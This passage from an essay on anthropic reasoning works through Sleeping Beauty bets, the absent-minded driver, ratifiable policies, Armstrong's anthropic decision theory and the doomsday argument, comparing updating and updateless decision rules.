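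His more damaging reply is that agents who avoid anthropic updating can fail by the same standard. They use a minimal form of SSA, which rules out worlds where nobody makes the agent's observation and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds unchanged. For an evidential agent, this gives the policy that is best according to the prior, as long as the agents who choose as it does are exactly those in the same epistemic situation and it cares about their payoffs as much as its own.

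Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) broke the first condition by giving Beauty's wakings different but equally irrelevant information. Coloured rooms can illustrate this. Suppose that on tails Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue room, in random order, and on heads she wakes only once, in a room whose colour is decided by a second coin. If she sees red, even the minimal rule now makes tails twice as probable as heads, because a red waking was certain on tails and had only an even chance on heads. Since the colour doesn't matter to the bet, she expects to make the same choice in the blue room, and she counts the tails winnings twice. She therefore bets as if the odds were 4:1 in favour of tails, even without SIA, and Briggs's bets now cost her almost $5.

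The opposite error occurs when people share an epistemic situation but don't choose alike, or don't care about one another. In DiGiovanni's example there are ten people in a room. If a coin lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random; if it lands tails, all ten get one. He offers each person in a red jacket $(1 + C) on heads in return for $1 on tails. Before the toss, each person's expected gain from accepting whenever asked is

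½ · 1/10 · (1 + C) − ½ · 1

which is positive only if C is greater than 9. Under the minimal rule, a person who sees a red jacket still gives heads a probability of 1/2, because somebody would have had a red jacket either way. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts for any C above zero. SIA makes tails ten times as probable as heads, so a selfish agent who uses it accepts only when C is greater than 9, exactly as the prior calculation recommends.

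An evidential agent therefore can't settle on one anthropic rule by asking beforehand which gives the best results, since the best rule varies from problem to problem. An updateless agent avoids this difficulty because its choice doesn't depend on which anthropic rule it uses.

### Reasons for holding the beliefs

DiGiovanni thinks the betting arguments rest on a view he calls pragmatism, on which an anthropic belief is reasonable only if the agent acts on it and the resulting acts meet the standards of decision theory. He thinks beliefs don't need to be justified this way, because an agent tries to work out what the world is like and then acts on its conclusions. He also points out that under pragmatism, someone unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct would, oddly, have to adjust her credence in heads to match, and adjust it again if she became more selfish. Carlsmith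 has made a similar complaint about people who change their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, when they could simply bet that way.

DiGiovanni therefore offers an argument for updating that doesn't mention bets. To update on "I observe x", an agent needs to know how probable that observation is in each world w. He breaks this into parts:

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) · Σᵢ P(I am observer i | w, I exist) · [i observes x]

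The bracket is 1 if observer i sees x and 0 otherwise. Suppose that "I" refers to a first-person perspective that could equally have belonged to any observer in w. The sum is then the share of observers in w who see x. If the agent was certain to exist in any suitable world, this share needs no further factor, which gives SSA with all observers in the reference class. If the agent's chance of existing in a world was proportional to the number of observers there, multiplying the share by that chance cancels the total and leaves a quantity proportional to the number who see x, which gives SIA.

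The minimal rule follows if "I" instead names a particular person who could not have been anyone else. A reader objected that DiGiovanni grants this reading some merit but uses the other one without saying why. The objection is fair, because the derivation shows what SIA and SSA each assume about existence but doesn't show that anyone must start from a perspective that could have belonged to someone else. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the minimal rule and claims only that the alternatives are defensible.

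### The absent-minded driver

Another defence of updating, which avoids the conflict over standards, is that an agent with the right self-locating beliefs can update, choose the best act at each point, and still follow the best prior policy. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver's route has two junctions that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0 to him, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

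Since he can't tell the junctions apart, his policy is a single probability p of continuing whenever he reaches one. Its prior value is

V(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he plans to use p = 2/3 and finds himself at a junction. SIA weights each junction by how many times he should expect to be there. He is certain to reach the first and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Exiting is worth

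3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5

If he continues from the first junction, he will follow his plan at the second, which is worth 1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1 = 2. Continuing from the second junction is worth 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The figure of 8/5 is higher than 4/3 because it averages over visits to junctions, and the more rewarding journeys include two visits.

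The calculation is causal, since it changes what the driver does at this junction and leaves his behaviour at the other one as planned. Suppose he is an evidential reasoner instead. He then treats his choice of p as evidence of what he does at both junctions, and evaluates each p using the SIA credences that go with it. This gives

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

which is highest when p is about 0.53. The prior value of that policy is only about 1.28. The evidential driver counts the journeys that pass both junctions twice over, just as Beauty does with her two tails wakings.

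### Why a stable policy may not be the best one

A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it never prefers another act to one the policy prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that in problems like the driver's, every best prior policy is ratifiable for a causal agent that uses SIA. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves the same for updateless decision theory in a general setting. In her environments, the state changes in response to the agent's acts. The agent sees an observation in each state but remembers none of the earlier ones, so whenever it sees the same observation, it must choose among its acts with the same probabilities.

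The reason lies in the slope of V. If the agent slightly raises the probability of some act after an observation, V changes by the gain from performing the act once in each situation, multiplied by how often the agent expects to be in that situation. SIA credences are proportional to those expected visits. For the driver, continuing beats exiting by

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V, and the denominator is the expected number of junctions he visits. At the best prior policy, no small change can increase V, so no single act looks better than the ones the policy prescribes.

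As Taylor notes, this condition is necessary for the best prior policy but not sufficient. It checks only whether V rises as the agent moves slightly away from its present policy. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 for exiting at the first junction, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for driving past both. Then V(p) = 1 − p + 2p², and he should clearly drive on. Three policies are nonetheless ratifiable:

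| Probability of continuing | Prior value | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 7/8 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

A driver who expects to exit every time knows that he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would exit at the second and receive nothing, so he exits. He would do better by changing his behaviour at both junctions, but he reasons causally about only one at a time. The policy in the middle row has the lowest prior value, and it is ratifiable because V is flat there.

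The conciliatory defence therefore shows that an updating agent can follow the best prior policy without regret, but not that it will find that policy. If it starts with a bad but ratifiable policy, updating gives it no reason to switch. It would do as well as an updateless agent if it chose the ratifiable policy with the highest V, but it would then be using the prior measure in a way that defenders of updating say is unnecessary.

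### Treating a prediction as a copy

In the driver's problem, everything that depends on the agent's policy is the agent himself at another time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate whether the same reconciliation works when a predictor or another person is involved. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent. The agent can't then tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the opaque box, and if it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by

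½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = $499,500

so even a causal decision theorist takes one box. The same move would let an agent asked for $100 in counterfactual mugging pay, provided it thinks it might be a simulation.

The choice of anthropic rule matters when the predictor is less accurate. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. As in Sleeping Beauty, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. SIA gives the agent a credence of 1/3 that it is in the simulation. If the agent instead keeps its credence in tails at 1/2 and divides it evenly between the two occasions, that credence is 1/4.

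With $1 million at stake, both rules favour taking one box, but they can differ when the prize M is smaller. Under the prior measure, taking one box is better when ½M exceeds $1,000, so M must be above $2,000. SIA gives the same threshold, since its condition is M/3 > ⅔ · 1,000. The other rule's condition is M/4 > ¾ · 1,000, so an agent using it takes one box only when M is above $3,000. If M is $2,500, that agent takes both boxes, even though taking one is the best policy under the prior measure.

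Many predictors don't run simulations, and people resemble one another in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues therefore call anything that depends on the agent a dependant, and they use a dependence function to describe how it will behave for each policy the agent might follow. They construct suitable beliefs in four ways, each with its own condition.

| How the agent forms its beliefs | Condition on the dependence function | Result for a causal agent |
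|---|---|---|
| It models each dependant as running a fixed number of simulations of it, then applies SIA | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | Every best prior policy is ratifiable |
| It uses a series of simulation models that fit ever more closely | Continuous | Some ratifiable policies of the models approach the best prior policies |
| It uses a simulation model that is accurate near the policy it expects to follow | Differentiable, meaning that the function has a well-defined slope everywhere | Every best prior policy is ratifiable |
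| It weights each dependant directly, without simulations | Differentiable | Every best prior policy is ratifiable |

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to erase her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea receives 3 if both twins cooperate and 5 if she alone defects. If Theodora fails to cooperate, Dorothea receives 2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

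F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

No one in the story runs simulations, but Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, took the act that most of them chose with probability 5/6, and took the other act with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were seven of her, six in Theodora's simulations and one real. By SIA, her credence that she is in a simulation is 6/7. Three policies are ratifiable: always defecting (prior value about 2.08), cooperating with probability about 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with probability about 0.88 (about 2.19). These include the policy with the highest prior value, but also the one with the lowest, for the same reason as in the driver's problem.

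The fourth construction, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, replaces the imagined simulations with weights. Each dependant's weight reflects how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's policy. The agent's credence that it is in a situation is proportional to that weight times the expected number of times the situation occurs. The agent also assumes that its act may become a different or randomised act when the dependant performs it.

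In another version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates on both occasions with the same probability as the drugged Dorothea. Since this means taking a square root to find what Theodora does on each occasion, no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. With suitable weights, Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself and gains her an average of 0.6 if she is Theodora, so its advantage is

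5/6 · 0.6 − 1/6 · 2 = 1/6

and she cooperates, which is also the best prior policy.

Other credences also work. In the same problem, the local simulation method gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 that she is herself, and it too endorses cooperating. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the definition, and all of them make the same policies ratifiable. Since either number will do and neither twin is simulating the other, it is hard to regard 1/6 or 1/3 as something Dorothea has learned about who she is. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to behave as it does, but they also say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. By DiGiovanni's standards, this is backwards, because the beliefs follow from the policy they are meant to support.

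### The poisoned wine

Cooper and colleagues also prove that no acceptable set of beliefs achieves this in every problem. In their example, an agent chooses whether to drink a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if the agent's policy gave drinking any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. Any policy with some chance of drinking leads to poisoned wine, so the best prior policy is never to drink.

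If the agent expects to follow that policy, the wine is certainly good. Its beliefs must meet two modest requirements. First, it gives no credence to situations that could not arise under the policy it expects to follow, so it rules out having poisoned wine in front of it. Second, it gives some credence to being the person with the bottle, and thinks that in that position choosing to drink makes drinking more likely. If it is that person, drinking is worth 1 more than abstaining. If it is the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the person with the bottle won't drink anyway. Drinking therefore looks better, so the best prior policy isn't ratifiable.

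The problem arises because the predictor's behaviour jumps at zero. The earlier constructions rely on judging a small change of policy by what happens when one act changes, but here an arbitrarily small change is enough to switch the outcome between good wine and poison.

Another counterexample concerns randomising. The agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in one of them at random if the simulation took neither. If the real and simulated agents can toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which wins half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If their choices must match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither believes that each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it pays $1 for a box it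 expects to be worth $1.50 on average and finds it empty.

With his original payoffs, the absent-minded driver also has no ratifiable policy unless he can randomise. If he must either always continue or always exit, always continuing is the better policy. But when he expects to continue, he gives each junction a credence of 1/2, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth only 1. When he expects to exit, he knows he is at the first junction, where continuing once is worth 4 and exiting is worth 0.

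For someone who already accepts the best prior policy as the standard, these results are a reason to choose policies directly instead of searching for beliefs that lead to those policies. They give DiGiovanni no reason to change his mind, since he never claimed that updating would match the best prior policy.

### Whether any self-locating credences are privileged

Both defences use self-locating credences to guide choice. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no such credences are rationally required in the central cases. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that people often treat alike. The first is superficial self-location. Someone who wakes without an alarm, for example, may wonder what time it is, but she woke at exactly one time, and her body's sleeping habits determined when. Her credences can therefore draw on ordinary facts about how long people sleep. The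 second is pure self-location, in which an agent could know every fact about the world and still not know which of several identical observers in it she is.

Adlam illustrates the pure kind with an experiment that makes two copies of a person, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can ask what colour her hair is. No physical process placed "her" in one body rather than the other, so her credence has no such process to reflect.

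Adlam also does not think bets can settle the matter. For an ordinary chance process, an agent that wants to win as much as possible over many trials does better with some credences than others. But the copying experiment produces one blue-haired and one green-haired person every time, so a bet that gives $3 to the first and takes $2 from the second has the same result in every trial. Whether it is a good bet depends on how one weighs the two people's gains and losses. In her view, a credence used to make such a bet simply encodes the bettor's practical goals. She also denies that reason requires the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities one cannot tell apart. She draws on Bertrand's paradox, where the principle gives different answers to the same question depending on how one describes the possibilities.

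Sleeping Beauty is a mixed case, because Beauty is unsure about the coin as well as the day. Adlam leaves such cases aside, apart from a footnote in which she favours a credence of 1/2 in heads both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. This view keeps the two claims about credences from the three that Armstrong showed to be inconsistent, and gives up the claim that Beauty updates in the ordinary way between them. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, is sceptical on other grounds, arguing that the same inferences apply to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, whether or not they are observers.

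If Adlam is right, Elga's argument for 1/3 loses its first step, the equal credence in the two tails situations, and DiGiovanni's derivation loses the assumption that the agent was equally likely to be any observer in a world. Adlam believes the problem also affects scientific arguments that rely on self-locating credences, including some about multiverses, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, and Boltzmann brains (observers formed by chance fluctuations of matter). The constructions of Cooper and colleagues are less affected because they already allow many different credences for the same policy.

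This objection does not affect an updateless agent, because V contains no self-locating credences. The driver can calculate 4p − 3p² without considering which junction he is at. But the objection does not affect an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging either, if that agent is sure it is not a simulation. The agent has learned how a coin landed, which is ordinary evidence about which possible world is actual, and it can update on that evidence without any view about which observer it is.

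## How concern for one's copies decides anthropic bets

An updateless agent does not use self-locating credences, but it still has to value what happens in each world. If the coin lands tails, Sleeping Beauty may win the same bet twice and forget one of the wins, so she has to decide whether two wins are worth twice as much as one. Armstrong made this question the basis of anthropic decision theory, which he presented in a series of online posts in November 2011, including *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), and revised as a paper in 2017. On his view, Beauty's bets follow from the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2 and how much she cares about her other wakings, so she does not need a probability that today is Monday.

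In the comments on his post *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong grants that the theory is only the part of updateless decision theory that deals with anthropic problems. He wanted to derive it from assumptions that people working on those problems might already find natural.

### Choosing for every copy at once

The first of these assumptions, anthropic diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit her future self to a decision if that self will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself for both wakings, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, because the drug will erase her memory of the commitment.

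In some versions of the problem, there is no Sunday on which to commit to a decision. In the incubator version, a machine creates one person on heads and two identical people in separate rooms on tails, so nobody exists beforehand. Armstrong covers this case with a principle he calls irrelevant outside details, under which agents should decide alike in two problems that have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems came about. To motivate it, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten her life before Monday, and that someone offers to restore the memory for a fee while she decides. Intuitively she shouldn't pay, since the memory isn't relevant to her decision.

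DiGiovanni's kind of agent can accept the first principle and reject the second. It thinks a commitment binds only an agent that actually made it, so it would use the memory to check whether it had made one. The second principle therefore assumes part of what defenders of updating deny.

Armstrong's third principle, irrelevant inside details, is that agents should make the same decisions in any two situations with the same set-up, the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities for each agent. He states it for agents in general but needs it only when Beauty is selfish.

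Beauty has the same information and reasons the same way at both tails wakings, so she can't buy something at one and refuse it at the other. If she randomises, she uses the same probability each time. She therefore compares buying at every waking with buying at none. A causal decision theorist could object that this implicitly relies on evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that even a causal agent would want other agents, and its own future copies, to choose this way. That is a good reason to want everyone to follow the rule, but a causal agent could still prefer to exempt itself.

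Armstrong uses self-confirming linkings to extend anthropic decision theory to agents who aren't identical. A linking restricts the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming because believing it leads both to cooperate. If they instead believe "we will choose differently", each expects the other to cooperate and so defects, which makes the belief false. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. When several linkings are available and favour different agents, the agents have to bargain over which to adopt. The theory has no rule for this bargaining, which is one reason Armstrong doesn't present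 it as the ideal decision theory.

### The coupon that pays on tails

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is proportional to money. If she adds up the gains from every waking, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x

so she pays up to 2/3 of a pound. This is the right sum for someone who will spend all the money on a single cause, and for someone who wants to maximise the total welfare of everyone. It also suits someone who is selfish towards other people but doesn't mind which of her own copies benefits.

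If she averages the gains in each world over the copies there, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x

and she pays no more than 1/2. At a price of 60p, the first Beauty expects to gain 10p and buys, while the second expects to lose 10p and refuses. Both give tails a probability of 1/2 and know that it brings two wakings. Someone who saw only their purchases might conclude that the first used SIA and the second used SSA.

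An averaging Beauty's price also depends on whose welfare she includes. If she cares about N other people besides her copies, the average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(2 + N) and the average loss on heads is x/(1 + N). The highest price she will pay is then

x = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N)

which is 1/2 when N is zero, 4/7 when N is one, about 0.65 when N is ten, and approaches 2/3 as N grows. Armstrong compares this to a familiar difficulty with SSA, whose probabilities change with the choice of reference class. An averaging agent has to draw a similar boundary, but she is deciding whom to care about, so it is less surprising that the answer affects her choices.

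### Selfishness and personal identity

A selfish Beauty cares only about herself, so her price depends on who counts as herself. In the incubator version, Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with an equal chance of it being either, and on tails both exist. He defines two kinds of selfishness, corresponding to two views of personal identity.

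On the physical view, a person continues as long as her body does, so a physically selfish Beauty gives no value to a world in which only Snow White exists. On the psychological view, a person continues as long as her mind does. A psychologically selfish Beauty treats whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person has the same mind, but on tails she values only one of the two people who exist.

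| World | Probability | Value of buying if physically selfish | Value of buying if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | ½ − ¾x | ½ − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish agent's expected value is exactly half that of the agent who adds up all the gains. Halving every utility doesn't change any choice, so by the third principle the two agents pay the same price. The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the averaging agent, so she makes the same choices.

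The psychological definition is odd. If having the same mind makes Snow White count as Beauty when she wakes alone, it's hard to see why she stops counting when both are awake. Armstrong stipulates the two definitions and avoids arguing about personal identity. He thinks we should infer a useful concept of identity for an agent from what that agent cares about, not the reverse.

### A chocolate that Beauty will forget

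A further question is whether two identical pleasures are worth twice as much as one. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) tests this by having Beauty choose between two chances at a piece of chocolate each time she wakes. The first gives her the chocolate if the coin landed heads. The second gives it to her with probability p, using a random number generator that runs afresh at each waking. Matolcsi considers defining her probability of heads as the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

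If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, she is indifferent when

½ = ½p + ½ · 2p

which gives p = 1/3. Suppose instead that having the same pleasure twice, and forgetting it both times, is worth no more than having it once. On tails she then cares only about the chance of getting at least one piece, which is 1 − (1 − p)². She is indifferent when

½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²)

or p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between zero and one is (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382.

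Matolcsi thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first. If it adds half as much, the indifference point is 3 − √7, or about 0.354. These people all agree about how the coin behaves. Matolcsi finds it unnatural for a probability to depend on the value of a repeated pleasure, and takes this as a reason not to define probability by such bets.

The figure of 0.382 also depends on running the random number generator separately at each waking, which gives Beauty two chances of a chocolate on tails. If the researchers ran it once and used the result at both wakings, an agent who counts repeated pleasures once would be indifferent at p = 1/2.

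A commenter on the post doubts that the lower valuation could ever apply to a human. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown state, so Beauty's two experiences would always differ a little. The commenter thinks two different experiences should count double, as they would if two people ate the chocolates. But someone who values variety could reply that a tiny physical difference doesn't make the second chocolate worth as much as the first.

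### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment to make SIA look absurd. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them he is already almost certain that the larger one is real, because it contains so many more observers. Armstrong points out that the answer depends on how many people are in the philosopher's own position. If there were one such philosopher in each universe, SIA would give him no reason to favour either.

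Suppose that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains ten, and that each universe has a prior measure of 1/2. He can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. If he adds up every philosopher's gains, buying is worth

½(−x) + ½ · 10(1 − x) = 5 − 5.5x

and he pays up to 10/11, or about 91p. This is also the probability SIA gives the large universe. If he is psychologically selfish, he values only one gain in each universe and pays at most 50p.

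Now suppose the large universe contains a thousand such philosophers, and an experiment that is right 95 percent of the time indicates that the universe is small. A psychologically selfish philosopher now pays no more than 5p. One who adds up the gains still pays up to 98p, because

0.95(−x) + 0.05 · 1,000(1 − x) = 50 − 50.95x

The large universe has only a 5 percent chance of being real, but if it is, a thousand people win together. Armstrong considers this no stranger than any other case where a large payoff outweighs a small probability in expected utility. Many people do find those cases strange, so the difficulty remains, though it now concerns what the agent values rather than what it believes.

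His treatment of selfish philosophers also needs a qualification. He says they would bet at even odds, but his own definitions give that result only for psychological selfishness. With ten possible philosophers, a physically selfish one has a one-in-ten chance of being the person who exists in the small universe. For him the coupon is worth

½ · 1/10 · (−x) + ½(1 − x)

so he too pays up to 10/11. He gets no benefit from the other philosophers' winnings. He pays this much because most of the possible losses fall in worlds where he doesn't exist, and he gives those worlds no value. This is the kind of preference that Fallenstein doubted anyone has.

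### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument holds that humanity is likely to die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, credits the astrophysicist Brandon Carter with conceiving it and Richard Gott and John Leslie with later developing it. He illustrates it with two urns. Suppose one contains balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other balls numbered 1 to 100. If you pick an urn at random and draw ball number 7, the ball is ten times more likely to have come from the urn with 10 balls than from the one with 100.

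Now replace the balls with people in order of birth. Either 10 people will ever live or 100 will, each with a prior probability of 1/2, and you know that you are the seventh. If you reason as a random member of the human race, as SSA recommends, the probability of early extinction rises to

(½ · 1/10)/(½ · 1/10 + ½ · 1/100) = 10/11

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) notes that the argument requires this sampling assumption. SIA first makes the larger population ten times as probable because it contains ten times as many people, which cancels the effect and returns the probability to 1/2.

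Anthropic decision theory turns the argument into a choice between coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives to reach 100 people, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. An agent who adds up welfare values them equally. An agent who averages welfare over everyone who ever lives divides the pound by the final population. The survival coupon is worth

½ · 1/100 = 0.005

to her, and the coin coupon is worth

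½ · (½ · 1/100 + ½ · 1/10) = 0.0275

She strongly prefers the coin coupon. A guaranteed pound would be worth 0.055 to her, eleven times as much as the survival coupon. Someone who assumed that she valued total welfare would therefore infer that she gave survival a probability of 1/11, exactly as in the doomsday argument. But she believes throughout that survival has a probability of 1/2. She values the survival coupon less because a pound changes the average less in a larger population, which is no reason to think extinction more likely.

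Averaging welfare also affects how much she invests in the future. In *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory* (2015), Armstrong considers a resource that people can consume now or pass on to the next generation, where it produces r times as much utility. Humanity survives to the next generation with probability p, and each generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q. An agent who adds up welfare passes the resource on if pr is greater than 1, while one who averages does so only if pr/q is greater than 1. If p = 0.8, q = 1.2 and r = 1.3, these figures are 1.04 and about 0.87, so the first agent passes it on and the second consumes it, even though the example involves no copies or self-locating beliefs.

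The same post deals with an argument by Katja Grace that SIA can itself raise the probability of doom. It concerns the Great Filter, whatever it is that stops life from spreading through the universe. Worlds where the filter comes late contain more civilisations like ours, so SIA makes a late filter more likely. Suppose it is equally likely to be early or late. If it is early, ours is the only civilisation at its stage. If it is late, there are nine, and each has a 50 percent chance of destruction unless it pays for protection. If survival is worth 100 units, a civilisation that considers only itself pays up to 25. One that adds up the results for all civilisations and treats their choices as linked compares a wasted cost C in the early case with nine net benefits of 50 − C in the late one:

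9(50 − C) − C = 450 − 10C

and pays up to 45. It acts as if a late filter had a probability of 9/10, though it still gives it 1/2.

### Whether betting answers a question about belief

Armstrong says seven philosophy journals rejected his paper. The referees gave various reasons, but he thinks some were committed to treating anthropics as a matter of probability and disliked his decision-based approach. He has called the paper "an interesting irrelevance" to philosophers who work on anthropic probability. They ask how confident Beauty should be in heads, a question his theory doesn't answer.

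*Beauty and the Bets* gives a good reason to separate what Beauty should believe from how she should bet. Hearing about a new betting scheme shouldn't change how likely she thinks heads is. Armstrong agrees that her choices don't reveal her credence, since SIA with causal reasoning generally leads to the same bets as a credence of 1/2 with evidential reasoning. For him this is a reason to doubt the credence itself, because the strongest arguments for having subjective probabilities rely on connecting them to choices, and in these cases her choices fit more than one probability.

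There may still be a correct number for Beauty's credence. On DiGiovanni's view of belief, her credence can be reasonable whether or not anyone could infer it from her bets. One reader of Matolcsi's post said that people should have good reasons for their bets, and that probabilities are meant to supply those reasons.

A Beauty who cares only about accuracy still faces Armstrong's question, however. Suppose she wants to minimise the square of the difference between her credence c in tails and the truth, which is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. If she adds up the errors at every waking, her expected error is

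½c² + ½ · 2(1 − c)²

which is lowest at c = 2/3. If she averages the errors in each world, the factor of 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2. Appealing to accuracy therefore doesn't settle the matter until she decides whether being wrong twice on tails is worse than being wrong once. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to justify 1/2 or 1/3 by its average accuracy, though DiGiovanni, who derives his credences from the probability of his evidence, doesn't rely on such a justification.

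Armstrong's theory still relies on some beliefs, including the coin's probability of 1/2 and, more generally, the probability that someone outside each world would assign to it. One critic objected that this only hides the difficulty, since nobody occupies such a standpoint. Armstrong replied that SIA and SSA need the same starting probabilities. He rejects only the further question of which copy one is. He says that an agent with a Boltzmann brain duplicate is both of them and controls what both do. An unselfish agent can usually ignore the duplicate, because the duplicate's actions have no consequences.

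Another critic, in *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems*, objects that the theory counts utilities where it should use probabilities, and so doesn't maximise utility in the standard sense. This is mistaken for agents who add up or average welfare, because each of them assigns one utility to each whole world and multiplies it by that world's probability, as in the formula for V. The objection is stronger for selfish agents, because two selfish copies in the same world rank its outcomes differently.

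### Turning selfishness into a preference about worlds

Dai has pointed out that updateless decision theory can't use selfish preferences until someone converts them into utilities over whole worlds. The formula for V requires such utilities, and "I get the pound" doesn't describe a whole world until one says who "I" is. Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness identify "I" in different ways. They lead to different prices, so the conversion helps determine the price of a bet, as anthropic probabilities used to.

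An example of Dai's shows how badly a conversion can go wrong. An experimenter flips a fair coin and tells 99 people the truth about how it landed and one person the opposite. You hear "heads". How much should you pay for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads? If you average the results over all 100 people, you should pay up to 99 cents, which seems right. If you average only over the people who heard what you heard, then at a price of x dollars you gain 1 − x on heads and lose x on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so you should pay no more than 50 cents, as if the experimenter had told you nothing. The second conversion looks natural for a selfish person, who might well care only about the people she could be.

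Selfish preferences can also change when an agent learns where she is. Suppose that in the incubator version the person created on heads is always in Room 1, and that a selfish agent who doesn't yet know her room averages over the people she might be. A dealer offers to sell her a coupon for 60p that pays £1 on heads, but the sale goes through only if she is in Room 1. On heads she gains 40p. On tails she is equally likely to be in Room 1, where she loses 60p, or in Room 2, where there is no sale, so her average loss is 30p. The deal is worth ½ · 40 − ½ · 30 = 5p to her, and she accepts.

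She then learns that she is in Room 1. She now cares only about the person in that room, and since each outcome of the coin toss still has a probability of 1/2 in the calculation, the coupon is worth 50p to her. She sells it back for 55p and loses 5p whichever way the coin landed. If she had been in Room 2, she would have gained nothing. An agent who added up everyone's gains would value the coupon at 50p both before and after learning the room, and would refuse the first trade.

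Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because selfish agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. The 5p loss only partly supports this conclusion. Before the agent learns her room, the loss gives her a reason to adopt a preference she will keep afterwards, but once she knows she is in Room 1, she has no selfish reason to keep caring about what happens in Room 2.

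## The view that measure is a fact about the worlds

Some people take measure to be a fact about the worlds themselves, so that one world has more of it than another because it is more real or contains more conscious experience. A reflective agent should then give more weight to the world with more measure, whatever the agent's tastes. The agent also has a reason to go on counting the other worlds after learning which one it is in, because they are no less real than before. Similarly, when Armstrong's selfish agent learns which room she is in, the person in the other room remains as real as before.

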